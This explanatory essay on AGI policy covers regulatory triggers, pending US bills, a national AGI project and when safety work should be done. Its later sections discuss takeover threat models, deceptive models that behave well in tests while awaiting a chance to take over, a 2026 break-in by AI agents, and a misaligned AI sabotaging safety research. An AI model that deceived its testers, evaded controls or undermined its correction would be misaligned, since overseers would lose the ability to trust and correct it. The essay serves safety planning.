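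The exercise had two turns. In the first, US intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to respond, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

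The exercise shows how advisers who mean different things by AGI could hear the same company announcement and recommend opposite policies, which could contribute to a serious mistake. But the participants brought their own definitions, and people who already favoured confronting China may have preferred a definition that justified it. To find out whether the definition caused the advice, the organisers would have to assign definitions at random.

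Participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true, whatever they meant by AGI. They wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI well enough to make that judgement. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, about the same RAND initiative, calls the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". A government could still check whether the company's system could do what the company claimed.

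### Four possible triggers

A law could take effect when a company declares AGI, when a developer uses a certain amount of computing power to train a model, when a model shows a specific dangerous ability, or when AI has caused measurable harm.

| Trigger | Can officials observe it? | Can companies game it? | False alarms | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of AGI | They can observe the announcement but not AGI itself | Very easily | Likely if declaring AGI brings money | Likely if declaring AGI brings restrictions |
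| Training compute | Fairly easily, with access to company records | Yes, by staying just under the limit | Common, because a large model may be harmless | Can apply before training ends, but may miss efficient models |
| Specific capability | Yes, with good tests and access to the model | Partly, through the choice of tests and settings | Depends on the test | Early if testing comes before any use |
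| Measured harm | Often, though the cause may be unclear | By not reporting incidents | Few | Always after some damage |

A declaration of AGI is the worst of the four triggers for policy. AI Snake Oil points out that companies may have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI, and argues that this should not change what policymakers do. Companies would have reason to declare AGI early if the law then subsidised them, and to avoid declaring it if the law then restricted them. An independent panel could make the declaration instead, but it would still need a definition. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever writes the definition also decides when regulation begins, and that a safety standard is suspect if the company it regulates wrote it. Even an honest declaration could come too late, because a system could be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity before it met any definition of AGI.

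Training compute is much easier to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls thresholds of this kind "imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that policymakers first decide what they want to achieve, then choose a threshold that serves this aim. It also recommends that lawmakers be able to change both the measure and the number later.

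This flexibility matters because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Suppose a law covers models that use more than 10^26 operations in training, and the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. Two years after the law passed, a developer could match a model trained just over the limit with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, far too few for the law to apply. Sarma and colleagues add that companies can design models to stay under a threshold. They can also improve a model after training, as OpenAI did when it tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings. Regulators can therefore reasonably use compute to choose which models to test, but it is a poor way to decide which are dangerous.

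Leading AI companies already use capability thresholds. Sarma and colleagues cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which all require stronger safeguards when a model develops specific dangerous abilities, whether or not it counts as AGI. These companies still talk about building AGI, but their safety frameworks follow the replacement view.

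Capability thresholds are useful only to the extent that tests can show when a system has crossed them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress is also hard to test, since METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic fell both above and below it. A narrower ability, such as breaking into a particular kind of computer network, would be easier to test.

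Harm is politically the most convincing trigger for government action. In September 2026 the advocacy group ARI and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents with AI agents had made binding federal standards necessary (ARI, 2026). Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting such incidents because even well-designed rules will not prevent every accident. But they also want policymakers to use modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. A government can wait for evidence of harm when the harm is small and reversible, as with many kinds of consumer fraud, but not when it is as large and irreversible as an engineered pandemic.

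The triggers work better together. A regulator could use compute to decide which models need testing, use the test results to decide which safeguards those models need, and use incident reports to find out what the tests missed. It could do this without deciding whether any of the models was AGI.

### What the bills in Congress depend on

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would prohibit an endpoint, superintelligence, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems.

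The list of precursors shows why it is hard to write a law around an endpoint. A law that banned only superintelligence might take effect too late to be enforced. To act earlier, legislators have to describe what comes before superintelligence, and a broader description is more likely to include systems that people already use safely. Casar has since called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban is narrower than one on superintelligence and concerns the process that would make an endpoint dangerous, but legislators would still have to decide how much AI assistance in research is too much.

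Most of the other proposals do not depend on reaching AGI or superintelligence. The table gives the main condition in each:

| Proposal | What the rules depend on | Endpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or its listed precursors | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards, with limits on how fast abilities may grow | No |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | No |
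| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Outside evaluation, with a government power to block dangerous models | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training compute above 10^26 operations | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Annual revenue above $500 million | No |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest because government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

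Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act's sponsor, asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) whether Congress was asleep "as we hurtle towards AGI and the unknown". But his bill would require approval for advanced models whether or not they are AGI. This fits the focusing view, because the prospect of AGI is a reason to legislate but does not decide when the law applies.

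The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the argument for a sudden change. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs they use. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be fairly easy to check, but limits on the growth of abilities would be harder because CAISI would have to choose how to measure and average those abilities.

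Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI monitor self-improvement before deciding what to do about it. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as influencing when developers build AI above "a specified capability level", so even a general slowdown needs a threshold, though not one called AGI.

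The remaining conditions in the table are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft Great American AI Act defines large developers by their revenue, but a new company with wealthy investors could train a dangerous model before it had any revenue. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models for government testing. This is a more suitable use of an imperfect measure, because a harmless model above the threshold would be tested rather than automatically banned.

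Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would restrict models based on expected harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These conditions would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but officials might suspect that a model could cause such harm and be unable to show that it was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today.

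### A national project to build AGI

The most ambitious policy based on the endpoint view is a national project to build AGI before any rival does. Its supporters think the first country to build AGI could gain a lasting military and economic advantage, and that the government could provide what companies lack. In RAND's exercise, participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and some saw a case for giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. American policy already reflects part of this reasoning. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration's focus on winning the global AI race, particularly against China.

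The case for racing is strongest if AI soon speeds up its own development. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival. At today's pace, its lead amounts to six months of progress. But if progress becomes ten times faster once a country reaches a certain point, the leader will make five years of progress at today's pace before its rival reaches that point. That could decide a conflict if the leader could turn its new abilities into working weapons or defences in time.

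Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any country could keep such a lead. They argue in AI Snake Oil that no government could keep the necessary knowledge secret, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They argue that countries gain more by using AI well than by inventing it first, and that America's real advantages are in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. A government that accepted this argument would spend less on reaching AGI and more on helping hospitals, factories and public agencies use AI.

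Supporters of a national project could answer that the government would impose stricter secrecy than companies do now. Secrecy might slow the spread of knowledge, but rivals could still learn from products on sale. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese companies can train models on the outputs of American ones, and can steal models and algorithms. They conclude that slowing American development would slow China too. By the same reasoning, faster American development could speed up China's progress unless security improved first.

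Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast with the Manhattan Project implies that a project to build AGI would have no clear stopping point. Officials could declare victory when a system matched the median skilled adult, or continue until it matched the best experts, which might take years longer. At each stage, they could justify more spending by pointing out that a rival was still working. The government could avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing a narrower aim, such as an AI system that can carry out a particular kind of military research. Congress could then check whether the project had succeeded, but the project would no longer be aiming for AGI.

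The same objection applies to export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and other technology to rival countries. If AGI would settle the competition, the controls would have to work only until one side reached it. Otherwise, the government has to enforce them indefinitely while rivals develop their own chips and look for other ways to buy foreign ones. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a 2025 Senate bill that would prohibit all exports of AI technology to China. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, about how its chips were diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he denied knowing about it.

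Export controls can be useful even if competition over AI never ends. Suppose AI becomes much better at finding flaws in software, and controls delay a rival's access to that ability by six months. Hospitals and power companies could use the time to repair their systems. A government therefore needs to estimate how long the controls will delay a rival and what they will cost, as it would for any other security policy, but it does not need to believe that the delay will last until AGI.

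*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and keep as many options open as possible for the long term. The strategy rejects both racing and slowing down. It is a version of the focusing view because AGI helps officials decide which dangers to prepare for, but the strategy does not depend on who builds AGI or when.

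### Automatic tripwires or decisions case by case

Even with a good trigger, a government has to decide how automatic its response should be. Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires", which would set off a particular response as soon as AI crossed a threshold. They observe that AI passed professional examinations and mastered difficult tests, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

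They do recommend triggers for reassessment, which would require officials to review their plans but not to adopt any particular policy. For example, officials should reconsider plans based on slow progress if AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Events since February 2026 weaken the claim that no single milestone changes policy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyber capabilities in April. The shift was most noticeable among senior officials in the Trump administration. In this case, a demonstrated ability changed policy without a prior commitment to act.

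The response was also hard to predict. In August, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) described a letter in which five Democratic senators criticised the administration's treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They called its standards for judging a model's national security risk opaque. As members of the opposition, the senators had political reasons to complain. Still, if the standards are opaque, companies cannot prepare to meet them, and the public cannot tell whether officials have treated companies alike.

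The case for automatic responses is that officials who wait to see what happens may never act. A company will lobby against restrictions on a finished product, and each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last. Legislators will find it easier to be impartial if they agree on a threshold before they know which company will cross it. Earlier milestones did not change policy, but this could be an argument for automatic responses as well as against them, since nobody had committed to act when AI reached those milestones.

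The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose developers release 40 advanced models a year, two of them dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones, so an automatic ban on flagged models would block about two safe models for every dangerous one. If the government instead gave each flagged model a second test, independent of the first and equally accurate, about 81% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. But requiring two failures would miss 19% of dangerous models, compared with 10% for one test.

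A sensible government would make the less burdensome responses automatic and give officials more discretion over the more burdensome ones. If a model crossed a threshold, the company could automatically be required to notify the regulator, secure the model against theft and allow further testing. Officials would then decide whether to delay or block the model. Anthropic's draft bill includes one such automatic step, which would require outside evaluators who find an imminent risk to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

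Officials can also prepare decisions in advance without committing to them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) recommends "playbooks" for using capabilities such as biological surveillance and early-warning systems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise, run four times, in which participants were asked to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials who had rehearsed that scenario would have been better prepared for the break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, even though that incident was much smaller.

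Playbooks help only if officials use them, so the law also has to settle what happens when officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so inaction would delay the release. If the government only had the power to block dangerous models, inaction would let the release go ahead. A compromise would be to hold any model that crosses a threshold for 60 days unless officials clear it sooner and publish their reasons. A false alarm would then delay a release by at most 60 days, and officials would have time to investigate before the model was released. But a rule about release would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research, where self-improvement would begin. To oversee such models, the government would need inspectors inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, but most of that bill's measures would not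 take effect for 18 months.

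## When safety work should be done

A safety measure that takes 18 months to prepare won't help against a danger that arrives in 12. Safety work includes alignment research, better security at AI companies, and new laws and institutions. Some of it takes years, so people have to decide what to start before they know how long they have. People with the endpoint view will try to finish the most important work before AGI arrives. On the focusing view, people can spread the work over the whole period leading up to AGI and learn from each generation of systems. Supporters of replacement would set a separate deadline for each danger.

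### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that there is an endpoint by which safety work must be done. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent system, because an unaligned one would kill everybody and leave no one to learn from the failure. Scientists usually solve hard problems by trying ideas that fail. Yudkowsky thinks people could work out alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so he thinks the leader cannot simply wait.

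A time limit and a single try are different problems. A commenter on a later essay by Yudkowsky illustrates this with an asteroid. If astronomers see it early enough, engineers can launch a mission to deflect it and launch another if the first fails, so they have a time limit but several tries. If they build a shield close to the Earth instead, they cannot find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, however early they finish. Starting soon helps with a time limit, but having a single try is a reason to want a design that people can trust without a full test.

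Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that gradual progress does not remove the problem. For example, France started building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. In 1940 German troops came through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to delay them for at least three days. The Germans crossed the border one battalion after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between battalions.

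Yudkowsky's other main example is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked into the feed lines during 11 months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce those 11 months exactly. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA's engineers understood the probe, and that the step from safe tests to a system that could kill everyone is much larger.

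These examples show that a single try can fail despite careful preparation, but not how likely failure is. Another commenter points out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and it succeeded. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, makes a similar point with a bottle of water. Taking a sip is in a sense a critical try, because the drinker could not learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after learning enough from similar tasks with lower stakes. The argument for an endpoint therefore needs a further premise, that people cannot learn enough about alignment from safer systems.

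Carlsmith links the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", which AI has if it could kill or disempower all humans by trying to. This threshold is not the same as AGI, since a general system could be easy to contain and a narrower one could be dangerous. It also depends on how well the rest of the world can defend itself, so some safety work could postpone the critical try or prevent it altogether. Carlsmith considers several ways in which AI could gain such an advantage:

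- One AI could take over alone. People can guard against this by making sure that others, including other AIs, are strong enough to stop it.
- Several AIs could take over by coordinating. This is harder to prevent, because people may need powerful AIs to restrain other powerful AIs. They can rely more on tools that are not AI agents, and restrict the channels through which AIs could make plans together.
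- Several AIs could seek power separately, until people can no longer regain control. People have a better chance of dealing with each incident if the incidents come months apart than if they come days apart.

### When lessons from weaker systems carry over

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems provide information, so the two disagree about whether people can learn enough.

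*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which responds to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives a fuller version of the gradualist case. Its author, also an alignment researcher, imagines successive models that do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, and later manage whole teams. If these models secretly wanted to take over, they would have to hide it perfectly for generations while still making mistakes at everything else. The author finds this very unlikely and expects people to see failures that grow in size, so a disaster would happen only after people had missed many chances to prevent it.

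The opposing side argues that a weak AI's good behaviour may reveal little about what it would do if it could take over, because it has no realistic chance of doing so. They compare testing an AI with choosing a dictator. If you let a colleague play at being dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power, he may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up, and behave quite differently once he commands an army.

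How much developers can learn from safety tests depends on how often a deceptive model would slip. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a model is waiting for an opportunity to take over. The model then passes 300 independent tests that an honest model would always pass. If a deceptive model slips in 1% of tests, it has only about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the developers can lower their estimate from 20% to about 1%. If it slips in only 0.01% of tests, it has about a 97% chance of passing them all, and the estimate hardly changes. More capable systems are probably better at avoiding slips, so developers may learn least from such tests when the danger is greatest.

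Lessons are most likely to carry over from one model to the next when a failure does not depend on the AI recognising an opportunity. If a model deletes files because it misunderstands an instruction, its developers can study the error and check whether the fix still works in the next model. Deliberate deception is harder to study this way. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets three conditions for learning about such problems in advance: researchers must foresee them, produce early versions of them on purpose, and find solutions that still work in more capable systems.

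Failures have come early, as the gradualists expected. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was far from a takeover, and the company had time to respond. But several people who replied to *A non-review* object that developers patch each failure without fixing its cause. Training can also remove the visible signs of deception without removing the deception. Early failures are therefore useful only if developers are willing to delay the next system until they understand what caused them.

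The dispute over how well lessons from current models carry over to more capable ones affects which research should come first. If they carry over well, developers should give priority to monitoring, incident reports and gradual release, which help them learn more from each model. Otherwise, they need methods that do not rely on good behaviour in tests, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They may also need time to develop a theory of how AI systems change as they become more capable.

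### A worked portfolio

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two safety projects. A new test for deception will be ready in six months and is worth 1 unit. An international inspectorate will take eight years and is worth 3 units. Neither is worth anything if it comes too late.

Suppose first that AGI is an event, with a 30% chance of arriving in year 3, 40% in year 10 and 30% in year 25. The quick project will be ready in every case, so its expected value is 1. The slow project will be ready only if AGI arrives in year 10 or year 25. That has a 70% chance, so the slow project's expected value is 70% of 3, or 2.1.

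Now suppose there is no single event, and the stakes fall in stages: 20% in year 1, 30% in year 4 and 50% in year 12. The quick project will be ready for all of them, so it is still worth 1. The slow project can affect only the last 50%, so it is worth 1.5. That is less than in the single-event case because in this example more of the stakes fall in the early years. If 80% of the stakes fell in year 12, the slow project would be worth 2.4.

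The slow project is worth three times as much, so it is the better choice whenever it will be ready for more than a third of the cases, or of the stakes. This holds in both versions of the example. But someone who plans only for AGI in year 3 would value the slow project at zero and drop it.

The foundation can usually do better by funding both the quick project and the slow one. The first few researchers on a problem tend to find the easiest improvements, so each additional researcher achieves less. Suppose a project's value rises with the square root of its funding, so a quarter of the money achieves half the value. In the version where AGI is an event, the foundation gets a value of 2.1 if it spends everything on the slow project. If it moves a quarter of the money to the quick project, it gains 0.5 there and loses only about 0.3 on the slow one.

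| Plan | AGI as an event | Stakes in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slow project only | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Best mix | 2.3, with 18% of the money on the quick project | 1.8, with 31% of the money on the quick project |

Both views of AGI favour a mix of earlier and later safety work, though in different proportions. A mix also means the foundation will have something ready if the danger comes early. The case for dividing the money is weaker when a project, such as a large training run, needs a minimum size.

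### The record of AGI forecasts

Planning around a single date is less reasonable when forecasts of that date are unstable. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031 at the start of 2025, and in November 2033 a year later. If a seven-year project starting in January 2026 needed to finish before AGI, a planner would have rejected it based on the first forecast and accepted it based on the second.

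Wiblin attributed the change partly to disappointment with reasoning models. They had improved quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in 2025 they did not become equally good at messier tasks such as organising an event, as people had hoped. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from letting the models think for longer, and companies did not have enough chips to keep increasing thinking time at the same rate. But Wiblin was unsure of this explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an earlier method stopped producing gains.

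Progress in 2026 then far exceeded many forecasts, as Benjamin Todd's October review showed. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

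These errors in forecasts of revenue and test scores are a good reason to give more weight to early AGI dates, and thus to quick projects, although they do not show how wrong the AGI dates are. Forecasts moved in opposite directions in 2025 and 2026, so the errors are a poor reason to replace one fixed date with an earlier one.

Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the median for full automation had been 2164. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues therefore place little trust in any particular year, and more in the growth of computing power, the amount of investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates.

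### Broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks people should plan for a wide range of dates for the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median estimate is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026.

Ord gives two reasons for such a broad range. Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and anyone who is confident of a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Many of those people are also very uncertain themselves, including some who are famous for a single date. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 the likeliest year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive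 by then, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms:

| When the AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| The current term | 28% |
| The next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the likeliest term would be preparing for something with a 35% chance of happening.

Ord thinks the concept of AGI is useful despite this uncertainty and the vagueness of the term. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers cannot say exactly when they enter the cloud, but they can see from below that they will have to pass through it, so they bring ropes. The concept of the cloud becomes less useful once they are in the mist and arguing about whether they have reached it. The analogy is a good defence of the focusing view for work that starts years ahead. It also suggests that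 people should switch to more specific measures as AI gets closer to the boundary, which Ord thinks has already happened.

He warns policymakers against choosing whichever credible date suits them. If a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the 80% chance that it won't is no excuse for doing nothing. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, because it probably won't until transformative AI is almost here, and by then only crude emergency measures will be left.

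Slow projects can also still be worthwhile when timelines are broad. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. New fields take longer to have an impact. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time, even allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

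Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, while people who already work on AI safety may be betting too heavily on AI arriving early. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum disagrees with the second point, giving a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years and saying most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter argues that work aimed at the near future has more leverage because the world will have changed less, the risk is higher and fewer people are working on the problem.

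If AGI is a single event, the quick project in the worked example overtakes the slow one only if it is worth more than 4.7 times as much when the danger comes early, in year 3, as in the later cases. If the stakes come in stages, the quick project has to be worth only twice as much in years 1 and 4 as in year 12. The argument for short timelines therefore depends on both the size of this advantage and how much of the danger comes early. Ord accepts part of the argument. He thinks direct work on AI safety is worth more now because the field is still neglected, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

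### Which kinds of work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered which tasks should come first. He started with a reason for delay that he called nearsightedness. People see distant threats less clearly than close ones, so research on a specific danger decades ahead may turn out to address the wrong problem. He thought it quite plausible that such research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

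Other considerations favour starting early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. People who acquire a skill early can use it for longer. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thought one early hour of movement building could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before, so adding researchers at the end can't make up for lost years.

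In 2014, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Ord therefore recommended putting more emphasis on strategy, skills and growth for about a decade, then shifting towards research on specific risks. That schedule would place the shift around 2024. The case for direct research has since become stronger, because many forecasters now expect human-level AI sooner and researchers can now study systems that already deceive people or break out of tests.

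### Robust and timeline-dependent measures

Some measures are useful whenever AGI arrives, while others help only if it comes early or late. Sarma and colleagues classify policies by how much they depend on timelines. They count continuous support for research among the policies that depend on them least, and they also want governments to have contingency plans for AGI in the near future. They admit that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the institutions and research programmes they recommend would not be ready in time.

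People could use independent testing, security against model theft, and a system for reporting incidents within a year or two, and would still need them in 20 years. A doctoral programme in AI safety needs more time. An emergency agreement between the current heads of the leading AI companies would be most useful if AGI came soon, because in ten years the people and perhaps the companies will have changed.

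Robust measures aren't always the best ones. In the worked example, the quick project is robust because it is worth 1 whatever happens, while the slow project is worth nothing if AGI comes in year 3. But the slow project has a higher expected value, and a foundation that accepted only robust projects would give that up. Robustness is a good standard for the minimum a government should have in place, but the government can take more risks with the rest of its budget.

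One plan can often serve several timelines. Sarma and colleagues find that preparing for difficult scenarios tends to produce tools that also work in easier ones. The reply that favoured short timelines similarly claims that work on early AI more often stays useful if AI comes late than work on late AI does if AI comes early. Ord's essay suggests some exceptions. If safety advocates predict disaster by a particular year and it doesn't happen, people may stop believing them. Advocates may also compromise their values to please politicians who will be out of office when the important decisions come. A plan for early AI is safer if it avoids such harms.

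### Dating the point of no return

A safety planner needs to know the point of no return, the last time at which people could still prevent a particular disaster. It could come before AGI, for example if rival governments commit themselves to a race that neither can stop, or if a company publishes a dangerous model that nobody can recall. It could also come well after AGI, if people keep the first AGI systems under control.

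When a commenter objected that Ord's definition of transformative AI was hard to measure, Ord replied that he wanted to forecast when people need to have solved alignment or paused AI development. A more precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote workers, would have required a second forecast of how that milestone related to the deadline. Its date might also have depended on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans.

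Planners can work backwards from the date by which safety work must be finished. Suppose a country expects that in year 6 its companies will be able to train models too dangerous to run without inspectors present. Passing a law will take two years, and recruiting and training the inspectors will take another three. The government has to begin by year 1, whether it expects AGI in year 5 or year 15.

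People may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it. Carlsmith notes that nobody will necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. Governments therefore need earlier, observable signs, such as how much AI research AI systems are doing, or the capability thresholds that some companies and proposed laws already use. They should leave a margin for error, because acting a year early is usually much less harmful than acting a year too late.

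People can also delay AGI. Another reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that the safety community puts too much effort into solving alignment and too little into gaining time. In the worked example with AGI as an event, suppose a treaty delayed the earliest arrival from year 3 to year 9. The slow project would then be ready in every case, and its expected value would rise from 2.1 to 3. The treaty would have to take effect within three years, so the foundation might need to fund it first.

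### Using AI for safety work during crunch time

AI might be able to do much of the safety work. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls the period when this would matter most "crunch time", when AI would be capable enough to contribute a lot to safety but not yet so capable that people had lost control. Developers would then put a large part of their AI labour into making the next systems safe.

Under this plan, people should start early on the work that AI is least likely to speed up, including passing laws, building trust between governments and training officials. Suppose a safety project needs six years of research and then two years of international negotiation. If AI makes the research ten times faster but cannot speed up the negotiation, the project will take 2.6 years instead of eight. Diplomats could save much of the remaining time by starting now, while some of the research could wait for better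 AI.

Developers also have to recognise crunch time soon enough to use it. They can look at how much research AI does and how fast progress is without agreeing on a definition of AGI, but even this is difficult. METR took 11 weeks to assess the acceleration at Anthropic, about a fifth of a year-long crunch time. Even then, Anthropic and Cotra disagreed about whether the company had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company that waited for everyone to agree could lose much of the period. It would be safer to decide in advance what share of AI labour will go to safety at each level of automation, and to begin before the evidence is conclusive.

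Another weakness of the plan is that people might rely on AI systems to find faults in AI systems. Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievability describes how a method of repair can itself break down. NASA designed the Viking 1 Mars lander so that engineers could correct its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. A misaligned AI doing safety research could similarly damage the process people were relying on to correct it.

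Before crunch time, researchers therefore need ways to check an AI's safety work without trusting that AI. They could plant known errors in a model's training and see whether the AI finds and reports them, or have people repeat a sample of the AI's experiments. Both methods will take time to develop, and researchers can test them on today's systems.
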